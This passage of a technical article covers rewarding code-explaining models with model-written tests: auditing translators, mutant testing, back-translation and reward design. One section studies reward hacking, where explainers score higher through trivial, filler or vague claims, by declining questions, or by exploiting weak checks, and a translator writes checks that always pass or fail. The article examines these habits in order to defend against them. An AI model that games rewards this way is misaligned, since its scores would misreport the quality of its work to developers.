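| Share of claims that are true | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Corrected estimate, using the starting error rates | 0.74 | 0.74 |

At the start, the false-pass rate across both kinds of claim is 0.26. It later rises to 0.55 because most false claims are then about running time. The pass rate barely changes, so the corrected estimate is still that 74% of claims are true, when only 56% are.

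Separate rates for each kind of claim would fix this example, but the mix can also change within a kind, for instance from claims about quadratic time to claims that distinguish n from n log n. Error rates can also change as a model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. So a is 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one, and a correction that used 0.32 for both would greatly overestimate the strong model's accuracy.

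Developers can't detect the change from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the record would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were wrong. More records from the same checker don't help. Someone has to independently check a sample of accepted answers. For an explainer, the sample has to come from its current claims, because the error rates from the start of training may no longer apply.

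## Auditing the model that writes the tests

Developers can measure a translator's false passes and false fails only on claims they already know to be true or false. To audit the translator, they collect such claims, have it turn each one into a test, and compare the results with the known answers. The resulting error rates show which kinds of claim the translator handles badly, and any correction to the reward depends on these rates.

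### The procedure

1. Collect true claims. They should come from the current explainer and concern functions like those in training. People verify each claim, because a translator that helped to pick the true ones would hide its own mistakes.
2. Make false claims by changing one detail of each true claim, such as a number, an error type or a condition. Confirm that each new claim really is false.
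3. Reword each true claim without changing its meaning.
4. Translate every version in a separate call, with the same prompt and settings as in training and no sign of which versions are false.
5. Run the checks and count false passes and false fails for each kind of claim. Count checks that didn't run or were undecided separately.
6. Have people read a random sample of the checks, including those with the right verdict.
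7. Repeat the audit whenever the explainer or the translator changes.

Claim 4 about `top_k` could produce these versions:

| Version | Claim | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `top_k(xs, k)` raises `ValueError` if k is negative | True |
| Reworded | A call to `top_k` with k below zero stops with a `ValueError` | True |
| Error type changed | `top_k(xs, k)` raises `TypeError` if k is negative | False |
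| Condition changed | `top_k(xs, k)` raises `ValueError` if k is zero | False |
| Condition changed | `top_k(xs, k)` raises `ValueError` if k is less than −1 | True |

The last change was meant to make the claim false, but every number below −1 is also negative, so the claim is still true. If the audit labeled it false, a correct pass would count as a false pass.

The rewordings matter because otherwise only the false claims would have edited text. A translator that writes faulty, failing checks for any unusual wording would then seem good at catching false claims.

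People need to read some of the checks that gave the right verdict, because a faulty check can be right by luck. For example, the claim about `k = 0` is false, so its check should fail. A check that calls `top_k(xs, 0)` and expects a `TypeError` does fail, but it tests for the wrong error.

### How many claims to test

Suppose 45 of 300 false claims pass. The false-pass rate is 15%, and the usual approximation gives this margin of error:

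1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300) = 0.04

The 95% interval is therefore about 11% to 19%. An exact calculation gives a slightly wider interval of about 11% to 20%. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many claims.

The interval is much wider for a single kind of claim, because each kind has only 50 false claims if the 300 are split equally among six kinds. Eight false passes among 50 claims about running time give a rate of 16%, with an interval of about 7% to 29%. Even if none of the 50 passed, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Translators probably find some kinds of claim much harder than others, so it makes sense to focus the audit on the kinds that the explainer uses often or that are hardest to test.

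These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Ten claims about one function may all fail because the translator can't construct its inputs, so 300 claims about 30 functions are weaker evidence than 300 claims about 300 functions.

### Running the checks on altered programs

Verifying hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so developers may want to automate part of the audit. They can, for example, run each check on mutants (deliberately altered programs), as Vikram and colleagues did with property-based tests. A good check should fail on any mutant for which its claim is false.

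Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, used mutants to score assertions that models had written from plain-English descriptions. They defined two measures:

- An assertion is correct if it holds for every test input when a trusted version of the program runs.
- Its completeness is the share of mutants on which it fails for at least one test input.

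We can use correctness to find assertions that are too strict and completeness to find those that are too loose. For example, an assertion that always holds is correct but has a completeness of 0.

Endres and colleagues had GPT-3.5 attempt 164 short Python problems, sometimes with instructions to include an error, and kept the attempts that failed the problems' tests as mutants. When GPT-4 wrote assertions meant to describe a function's whole behaviour, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the mutants on average. When it described only one aspect, 77% were correct, but those rejected only 52%.

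In a sample of GPT-4's assertions, those that checked the result's type rejected 27% of the mutants, and those that compared the result with a computed value rejected 89%. These rates fell to 14% and 82% for mutants that came from honest attempts at the problem. Deliberate mistakes in claims may also be easier to catch than honest ones, so an audit should also include false claims that the explainer made on its own.

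The assertions also caught some real bugs. Endres and colleagues tried GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, on 525 historical bugs in Java projects. For 64 of them (12%), at least one assertion failed on the faulty version and held on the corrected one. In one case, the documentation for a text-formatting method gave a maximum line width. GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeded that width, which exposed a mistake in how the method indented text.

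Newer models still write many assertions that are correct but too weak. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested five models on 420 methods from real Python and Java projects, with about 24 mutants per method. It counted a set of postconditions as complete only if the set was correct and rejected every mutant.

| Model | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
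| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 20.7% |

Claude's postconditions were more often correct, but GPT-5's were more complete, so an audit that measured only correctness would have favoured Claude despite its weaker checks. In a sample of 50 failures to reject a mutant, 78% occurred because the postconditions constrained the returned value too little. A short guide to the specification language raised Claude's correctness to 81.4%, but its completeness only to 28.3%.

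The scores didn't depend much on the choice of mutants. When Zhang and Zhai randomly removed about half of the mutation rules or half of the model-written mutants, average completeness changed by less than 4%. Roughly 20 mutants per method were enough for a stable result.

A single mutation score doesn't show what is wrong with a check. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a Java method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. A model's specification for the method wrongly excluded some valid characters and also constrained the result too loosely. Using this specification, a verifier rejected 36% of the mutants. Allowing the excluded characters raised the score only to 39%, even though it fixed one of the two faults.

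The scoring was also unreliable. An empty specification scored 9% instead of 0%, because the verifier failed on some mutants for unrelated reasons. An exact one scored 94% instead of 100%, because two of the 33 mutants behaved like the original. Misu and colleagues instead give the precondition and the postcondition separate scores for being too strict and too loose. Only 35.6% of the specifications that a verifier had accepted both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

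Checks of single claims have a further difficulty, because most mutants leave most claims true:

| Change to `top_k` | Claim 1: k largest | Claim 2: descending order | Claim 3: `xs` unchanged | Claim 4: error if k is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out `reverse=True` | False | False | True | True |
| Return `k + 1` items | False | True | True | True |
| Sort `xs` itself | True | True | False | True |
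| Raise the error only if `k < -1` | True | True | True | False |

A perfect check of claim 2 rejects only the first mutant, which is 25% of them. A check that also tested the number of items and the contents of `xs` would reject 75% but be too strict. The audit therefore has to count only the mutants that make the claim false, and something other than the translator has to identify them. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* handles a similar problem with a trusted postcondition.

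 In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a mutant's output serves as a wrong answer only if the trusted postcondition rejects it.

Mutants that break the program also can't help audit the check for claim 6, because that claim is already false. To find out whether the check is too strict, developers need to run it on a version of `top_k` that does keep a heap of k items, where it should pass.

### Translating the check back into English

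In back-translation, one model describes a check in plain English without seeing the claim, and another compares the description with the claim. Suppose the check for "returns its items in descending order" is `r[0] > r[1]`. An accurate description is "the first item must be greater than the second", which is stricter than the claim. A model that had read the claim might describe the check as a test of descending order and miss the difference.

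Amster and colleagues built claimcheck to do this for formal specifications. They compared it with a direct judge, a single model that sees both the requirement and the specification. Their benchmark has 3,234 requirement-specification pairs (1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle, 656 in Rocq and 362 in Dafny). The specification matches the requirement in 1,854 pairs and differs in 1,380, usually because of a deliberate change such as a negated statement or a different number.

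A judge could score well on such a benchmark by noticing which specifications had been edited. To prevent this, 1,029 of the matching pairs include a meaning-preserving rewrite, such as a double negation. A prover confirmed each of the Lean and Dafny rewrites, and the Isabelle and Rocq rewrites follow general rules of logic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Each score is the average of two percentages, the share of matches accepted and the share of mismatches rejected:

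| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain direct judge. Some of that gain came from the list, which claimcheck's judge also receives. Against a direct judge with the same list, the gain was 4.2 to 6.0 points.

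Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the correct specifications. In Lean, claimcheck rejected only 88.4% of the mismatches, while the direct judge with the list rejected 95.9%. The direct judge would have been the better choice there for an audit meant mainly to find false passes.

Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

- Removing the back-translation cost 2.8 to 6.0 points, measured on the version whose judge also sees the specification.
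- Showing the requirement to the model that writes the description cost 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of mismatches rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, so keeping that model from seeing the requirement mainly prevents false passes.
- Leaving some of the benchmark's harmless rewrites out of the list changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the list wasn't simply giving away the answers.

The benefit nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It scored 91.4 to 94.8 as a plain direct judge, and claimcheck came within a point of Gemini's score with the list in every language. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its plain direct score. These comparisons used the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the specification. That version had done worse with Claude, so the comparisons may understate the benefit for Gemini.

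The benchmark is also fairly easy. Plain negations made up 92% of the mismatches in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and all the specifications were short.

In an earlier comparison, back-translation did worse than a direct judge. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, used DeepSeek-V3 to check Lean translations of Chinese university entrance exam problems against human labels:

| Method | Accepted translations that were faithful | Faithful translations accepted | F1 |
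|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Judging each part of the problem separately | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Back-translation scored lower on F1, which combines the two percentages, because it rejected half of the faithful translations. But only 7% of the translations it accepted were wrong, compared with 27% for the direct judge, so it may still be useful where accepting a wrong check is worse than discarding a good one. The best method compared the translation with the problem part by part, much as an audit of single claims would.

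Back-translation can also miss faults that appear only when the check runs. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* gives an example in which a Java list should contain a new element at the position where a method inserted it.

One assertion in the paper crashes if the element is null. The English description didn't mention the crash, and the judge gave the assertion a perfect score. Running the assertion on generated inputs revealed the crash. A model might similarly describe the vacuous check `assert (r == [7, 9], "wrong order")` as a test of the order.

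### Comparing independent translators

Developers can also have several translators write a check for the same claim and treat agreement as a sign that the checks are right. This works only if the translators make different mistakes. Suppose two translators each pass 15% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will pass about 2% of false claims. But if two thirds of each translator's false passes come from a shared misreading, both will pass about 10%, and requiring agreement will remove only a third of the errors.

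Two language models are likely to misread a claim in the same way because they learn from similar text. For example, the claim that `top_k` raises `ValueError` unless `k` is positive is false, because `k = 0` raises no `ValueError`. But people often use "positive" loosely to include zero, so two models might both test only `k = -1`, and both tests would pass.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes specifications that contain two versions of each postcondition, one written for proofs and one that can run. A proof can show that the two versions agree, but a reviewer found that in 9 of 300 problems both versions misrepresented the problem in the same way. This rate underestimates the risk for unchecked translations, because these specifications had already passed tests and model judges.

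Adding a back-translation step doesn't remove the problem. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a text into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions agree. If the first translation misreads the text and the English accurately describes that misreading, the second logical version can repeat the error and agree with the first.

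If two checks of the same claim give different verdicts, at least one is wrong or the claim is ambiguous, so a person should read those cases first. The audit should also include some claims on which the translators agree, because translators that make the same error will give the same verdict.

### Better translators

One way to improve a translator without training it is to generate several translations and discard the bad ones. Monty, the system that *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* introduces, turns sentences about Java methods into assertions in five steps:

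1. A model writes five candidate assertions.
2. A test generator discards those that don't compile and finds out which of the others hold on generated inputs.
3. A model describes each candidate in English, and a judge scores how well the description's clauses match those of the original sentence. Monty averages eight scores and discards candidates below 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed the tests and the best-scoring one that failed.
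5. If both remain, Monty finds an input on which they differ and asks the user which result is right.

Keeping a failing candidate matters because the sentence may be false, in which case a correct translation should fail.

The evaluation covered 541 sentences, with the reference answers standing in for the user. The table compares how often a model's first assertion was correct with how often Monty's answer was correct when it gave one:

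| Sentences | GPT-oss, first attempt | GPT-oss with Monty | Qwen2.5-Coder, first attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder with Monty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, written by a model (416) | 85.3% | 92.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| True, written by a person (39) | 74.4% | 86.8% | 64.1% | 85.2% |
| Code deliberately made faulty (20) | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Sentence deliberately made wrong (66) | 54.5% | 61.3% | 16.7% | 22.7% |

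Both models did worst when the sentence was wrong, because they tended to write assertions that looked valid. The same tendency would let an explainer's false claims pass their tests. An audit of only true claims would have missed this weakness.

Across all the candidates, matching clauses had a ROC-AUC of 0.66, only slightly better than the 0.62 from asking a judge directly; guessing would give 0.5. Newer models also had less to gain. On a sample of 96 true sentences, Monty raised GPT-5.5's score from 88.5% to 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 90.6% to 92.6%.

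AuXSpec instead trains the translator, which turns a programming problem in English into a specification in Lean. Some conditions are easy to state but hard to run. For example, "n is the square of some whole number" seems to require a search through infinitely many numbers. AuXSpec pairs such a condition with one that can run, like trying every number from 0 to n. During training, it can then run the specification on examples with right and wrong answers, which takes much less computation than proving a theorem about each example.

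Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 19,492 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks. A specification gets the full reward of 1 if it compiles, accepts the right answers, rejects the wrong ones and satisfies model judges. Otherwise, the reward depends on the first requirement it fails.

Several rules discourage cheating. An output that hard-codes the test answers gets 0, and a test doesn't count unless it uses the code the model wrote. A specification that merely restates a solution gets 0.1, less than the 0.2 given for failing the tests, because a higher value would have reinforced such specifications on difficult problems.

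| Model | Held-out problems, one attempt | Verina, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 27B model before training | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| 27B model after training | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% |

Verina is a separate benchmark with specifications written by experts, and the models didn't see its test cases in this comparison. The improvement on Verina suggests that training taught the model more than how to satisfy its reward.

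Reviewers read 100 specifications that had passed AuXSpec's tests and judges, and found 90 correct. All ten errors concerned which inputs count as valid. Given the sample size, the true share of errors could be from about 6% to 17%, so a translator trained with tests and judges still needs human inspection.

AuXSpec's training problems come with accurate descriptions, but an explainer's claims may be false. A translator trained only on accurate descriptions may learn to treat every description as true. Training it for this task would probably require both true and false claims, with a reward when its tests pass the true claims and fail the false ones.

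That reward would create a new risk if the translator could see the function's body. The translator could judge whether the claim is true and write a check that always passes or always fails accordingly. It would do well in an audit that compared only verdicts, but its checks wouldn't test the function. Hiding the body makes this harder, and people who read a sample of the checks would notice any that were written this way.

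### What an audit report should state

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a translator, because it depends on the mix of true and false claims in the audit. A useful report gives the details below, shown here with invented numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Translator | Model version, prompt, settings, and what it sees (the function's signature but not its body) |
| Explainer | The version that wrote the claims, and how often it makes each kind of claim |
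| Claims | 300 true, 300 reworded and 300 false, about 150 functions that neither model saw in training |
| How people established the truth | Two people labelled each claim separately and agreed on 96% |
| False passes | 45 of 300, or 15% (95% interval 11% to 20%), with separate counts for each kind of claim |
| False fails | 30 of 300 original claims, or 10% (7% to 14%), and 39 of 300 reworded ones, or 13% (9% to 17%) |
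| No verdict | 22 checks didn't run and 31 were undecided, not counted as passes or fails |
| Human inspection | Of 100 checks with the right verdict, 8 tested the wrong thing |
| Automatic audits | The method, the models it used, and how often it agreed with the human labels |
| Gaps | Only 12 claims about thread safety, too few to estimate a rate |

Developers should keep the audit's claims out of the training data for both models and add new claims each time they repeat the audit. Otherwise, a later audit may measure how well the translator has memorized the old claims instead of how well it translates new ones.

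## How an explainer can raise its score without explaining better

The explanation of `top_k` passes five of its seven testable claims and scores 0.71. A model could instead write "It returns a list and takes two arguments". Both claims are true, so this explanation scores 1 even though it doesn't mention that the function picks the largest items. A reward based on the share of claims passed would favour the second explanation.

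The explainer doesn't have to plan this, because training makes high-scoring kinds of explanation more common. Six habits can raise the score in this way:

| Habit | Example for `top_k` | Reward rule that encourages it | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims | Only "Raises ValueError if k is negative" | The score is the share of claims passed, with no minimum number | True claims per explanation |
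| Trivial claims | "Returns a list" | Every pass counts the same | Share of altered programs for which the claim would be false |
| True but irrelevant claims | "Python's `sorted` also works on text" | Any true claim counts | Share of claims that someone using the function would need |
| Restating the code | "Calls `sorted` with `reverse=True`, then takes the first k items" | Claims about the code's text count as much as claims about behaviour | Whether people predict outputs better with the explanation than with the code alone |
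| Vague wording | "Handles edge cases gracefully" | The score leaves out untested claims | Share of claims with no verdict |
| Claims with weak checks | Guesses about running time | A pass counts the same however often false claims of that kind pass | Mix of claims during training, with the false-pass rate for each kind |

An explainer can also raise its score by adding trivial claims instead of omitting false ones. If the explainer kept its false sentence about the heap and added seven trivial claims, 12 of its 14 claims would pass and its score would be 0.86.

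Few experiments have looked for these habits in models that explain code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, describes CoaCor, which rewards a description of code for helping a search tool find the right snippet. That reward discourages vague descriptions such as "returns a list", which fits thousands of functions, but it doesn't test whether a description is true. The closest experiments on gaming a reward used other tasks, mostly long factual answers and answers graded against lists of criteria.

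### Rewards for accurate claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give long factual answers. Language models split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward was:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R

T is the number of claims, and F is the number that the search results supported. R is 1 if a model judge preferred the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

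The first term is almost the share of claims that pass. Adding 1 to the denominator lowers the score of very short answers, but for `top_k` the two trivial claims would still score higher (2/3, or 0.67) than the full explanation (5/8, or 0.63).

Chen and colleagues trained with several versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

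| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the most accurate claims had the lowest win rate, because the model had added true general statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

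Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same Llama model with this method and four others. They found that the reward rose with the amount of "filler", their term for claims that are true but off-topic. In one run without the relevance term, the model had to write a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for accuracy.

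Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies from Chen and colleagues' method, but the rate was 36% to 46% across all the methods that gave long answers. The experiment therefore shows that filler raises the reward, but it doesn't show that training produced more filler. Amatya and colleagues also ran only about a tenth of the original training.

Other methods in the same study taught the model to say less. After training with one of them, FAITH, the model wrote biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Its accuracy was 37.4%, the highest of all the methods, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model.

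Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, the expected reward for answering is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This exceeds 1 only if p is above 2/3, so the model scores higher by declining whenever its confidence is below that. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. The fifth run, which followed the published procedure most closely, avoided this.

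On 500 questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's released model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy was calculated only on the questions the model answered, and the share it declined had risen from 10% to 93%. A score for code explanations that leaves out untested claims can rise in the same way.

These results should carry over to code, even though running a test is usually more reliable than searching the web. More reliable checks would not have removed the incentive to add filler or to decline questions, because the filler was true and a declined question can't produce a wrong answer.

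### Rewards for covering a list

A reward for covering a list of points encourages longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, and a grading model decided which ones the answer met.

Three frontier models compared a model's answers before and after it was trained on medical questions with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85).

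The criteria are a likely cause, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Testing an explainer's claims would penalize false statements more directly, but explainers would still have an incentive to write long, tangential explanations.

A second problem was that a weak grader increasingly accepted criteria that frontier models rejected. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

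In 36% of the wrongly accepted cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader accepted something the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related statement. Splitting an explanation into atomic claims should reduce the partial matches, but a translator can still make the last kind of error by testing a property close to the one in the claim.

### Searching for a checker's mistakes

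A checker that works well on ordinary answers can fail when a model searches for high-scoring ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (M and Karmakar, 2026) showed this with programs made from six operations, such as adding 1 or doubling. Each task had a hidden target program, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight examples on which it gave the right output.

They also trained a simple judge to predict this score from the operations in a program, without running it. The judge then chose the best program from a growing number of random candidates. The table divides the true score of its choice by the true score of the best candidate:

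| Candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best score | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Beyond about 512 candidates, the judge's choices got worse in absolute terms too, while its scores for them kept rising. In a larger version with ten operations, a weak judge's choices stopped improving but didn't clearly get worse, and a stronger judge's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. A more capable checker can therefore keep making better choices as the number of candidates grows much larger.

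M and Karmakar also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python, using four kinds of reward:

| Reward | True score after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| A learned judge that never changed | 0.063 |
| The same judge, updated with another model's opinions | 0.288 |
| The same judge, updated by running 10% of the programs | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 |

With the unchanging judge, the true score first rose to 0.617 before it collapsed. These results come from a single run of each kind.

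Tests of an explanation run the program, so they are closer to the last row. But a translator writes the tests, and an explainer can find wordings that the translator handles badly. Suppose each wording of a false claim has an independent 15% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 20 wordings passes is then 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%, and training would reinforce the wording that passed.

M and Karmakar did not test whether a model learns to choose claims that are easy to get right, such as "returns a list".

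### Remedies and their costs

All the evidence for these remedies comes from tasks other than explaining code:

| Remedy | Habits it discourages | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of behaviours to cover | Fewer claims, trivial claims | Tested on medical and science answers | Rewards long answers unless the score also measures precision |
| A relevance term | Irrelevant claims | Tested on factual answers, with conflicting results | Relies on a model judge |
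| A charge for untestable claims | Vague wording | Proposed only | Discourages useful design reasons |
| Weighting claims by mutants | Trivial claims | A similar method tested on formal specifications | Many more test runs |
| Translators kept out of training | Claims with weak checks | Similar comparison tested with model judges | Translators may share mistakes |
| Human review of high scorers | All six | Proposed only | Reviewers' time |

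A list of behaviours for `top_k` could have seven topics: which items the function returns, their order, what happens to `xs`, negative values of `k`, values of `k` larger than the list, the method and the running time. The original explanation makes a true claim about five of them, while "It returns a list and takes two arguments" covers none. The claims should still come from the prose, because a model can give correct structured answers and still write a false explanation.

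A coverage list needs a second score to discourage padding. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combined the two in a reward called FORK:

1. A model divides the answer into sentences.
2. Each criterion has one point, which the sentences that address it share equally. If five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth.
3. Sentences whose total falls below a threshold count as unnecessary.
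4. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.
5. In the basic version, the reward is 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage), which is low if either is low.

They compared it with other rewards on medical questions:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against the original model | Length compared with the original |
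|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, with general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Telling the grader that answers should be necessary and correct barely helped. FORK lost about three points of coverage but produced much better answers. Using the ordinary average of precision and coverage instead reduced coverage to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

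For code, tests could replace the model's judgement of correctness but not of necessity. Necessity was also harder to judge, as the grader's correlation with a panel of frontier models was 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for correctness. A person or another model must also write the list of important behaviours for each function, and the explainer gains nothing from mentioning one that the list leaves out.

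Chen and colleagues raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% by adding a relevance term to the accuracy reward. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but their training was much shorter and the term added only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

Two people also labeled 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. A reward that deducted points for every "irrelevant" label would therefore penalize many useful claims. For `top_k`, a judge might label "leaves `xs` unchanged" an irrelevant detail, although it matters to anyone who uses the list again.

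Penalizing untestable claims gives an explainer less reason to be vague. Suppose a claim earns 1 point if it passes, loses 1 if it fails, and loses 0.2 if it can't be tested. If the checks are accurate, a specific claim with probability p of being true earns 2p − 1 points on average, so vague wording scores better only when p is below 40%. Without the penalty, vague wording scores better whenever p is below 50%.

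An explainer loses points for a vague claim but none for saying nothing, so it can raise its score by leaving out whatever it would have described vaguely. The penalty for vague claims therefore works best alongside a list of what the explanation must cover, with points deducted for omissions. The penalty should be smaller for claims about intent.

### Weighting claims by mutants

Passing a check means little if almost any program would pass it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), one programming task required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returned the same number could earn the full reward.

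One remedy is to run each claim's check on mutants of the program and weight the claim by the share that fail. With six mutants of `top_k`, the weights would be:

| Change to `top_k` | "Returns a list" | "Raises ValueError if k is negative" | "Returns the k largest items" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out `reverse=True` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Return `k + 1` items | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Drop repeated values | Passes | Passes | Fails |
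| Sort `xs` itself | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Raise the error only if `k < -1` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Raise `TypeError` instead | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| **Weight** | 0/6 = 0 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Only claims that pass on the original program should receive a weight. Otherwise, a false claim such as the one about the heap would look very informative, because its check fails on most mutants as well as on the original.

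Adding up the weights would reward an explainer for making the same claim twice. A better score counts each mutant once if any passing claim rules it out. The last column below combines this with the share of claims passed, using the same formula as FORK:

| Explanation of `top_k` | Claims passed | Mutants ruled out | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It returns a list and takes two arguments" | 2/2 | 0/6 | 0 |
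| Only "Raises ValueError if k is negative" | 1/1 | 2/6 | 0.50 |
| As written | 5/7 | 6/6 | 0.83 |
| "Raises ValueError if `k < 0`, then returns `sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]`" | 2/2 | 5/6 | 0.91 |
| As written, without the sentence about the heap | 5/5 | 6/6 | 1.00 |

The trivial explanation now scores 0, but one that restates the code scores 0.91. Mutants can't fix this, because a copy of the code describes its behaviour almost perfectly. Testing whether a model can rebuild the function from the explanation would have the same weakness.

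A true claim about running time also gets no credit with these mutants, because they all still sort the list. To credit it, the set would need a version of `top_k` with a different running time, such as one that uses a heap.

The closest test of this idea is in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. *SpecRL* paired real inputs with wrong outputs instead of changing the program. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the input `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` might be paired with the output 100. One specification required only that the result be at least as large as every item in a non-empty list, and it rejected one of four wrong outputs. A version that also required the result to be in the list rejected three.

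Half of the reward depended on the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejected, and a specification that was always true earned nothing. On a benchmark of longer programs, the share of wrong outputs rejected by a 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. It fell to 17.6% with a reward like the one in *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025). That reward gives full credit once a specification is at least as strong as a reference answer, so it can't encourage improvement beyond a weak reference.

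Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model with parts of the reward removed. The share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1% without the reward for rejecting them. It rose to 29.4% without the reward for passing the proof tool, but fewer specifications were then true of their programs than before the training. An explainer would likewise need a reward for true claims as well as informative ones.

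Producing the 58,256 wrong outputs cost only about $250. Calculating the rewards and comparing them within each group took almost half the training time, mostly because of the proof tool.

Mutants that behave exactly like the original program are also a problem, because no true claim about behaviour can rule them out. *MutDafny* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 284 mutants that specifications had failed to reject. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 revealed a weak specification and 50 were unclear. Equivalent mutants lower the maximum score for every explanation of the same function, so they affect comparisons between functions more than those within a training group.

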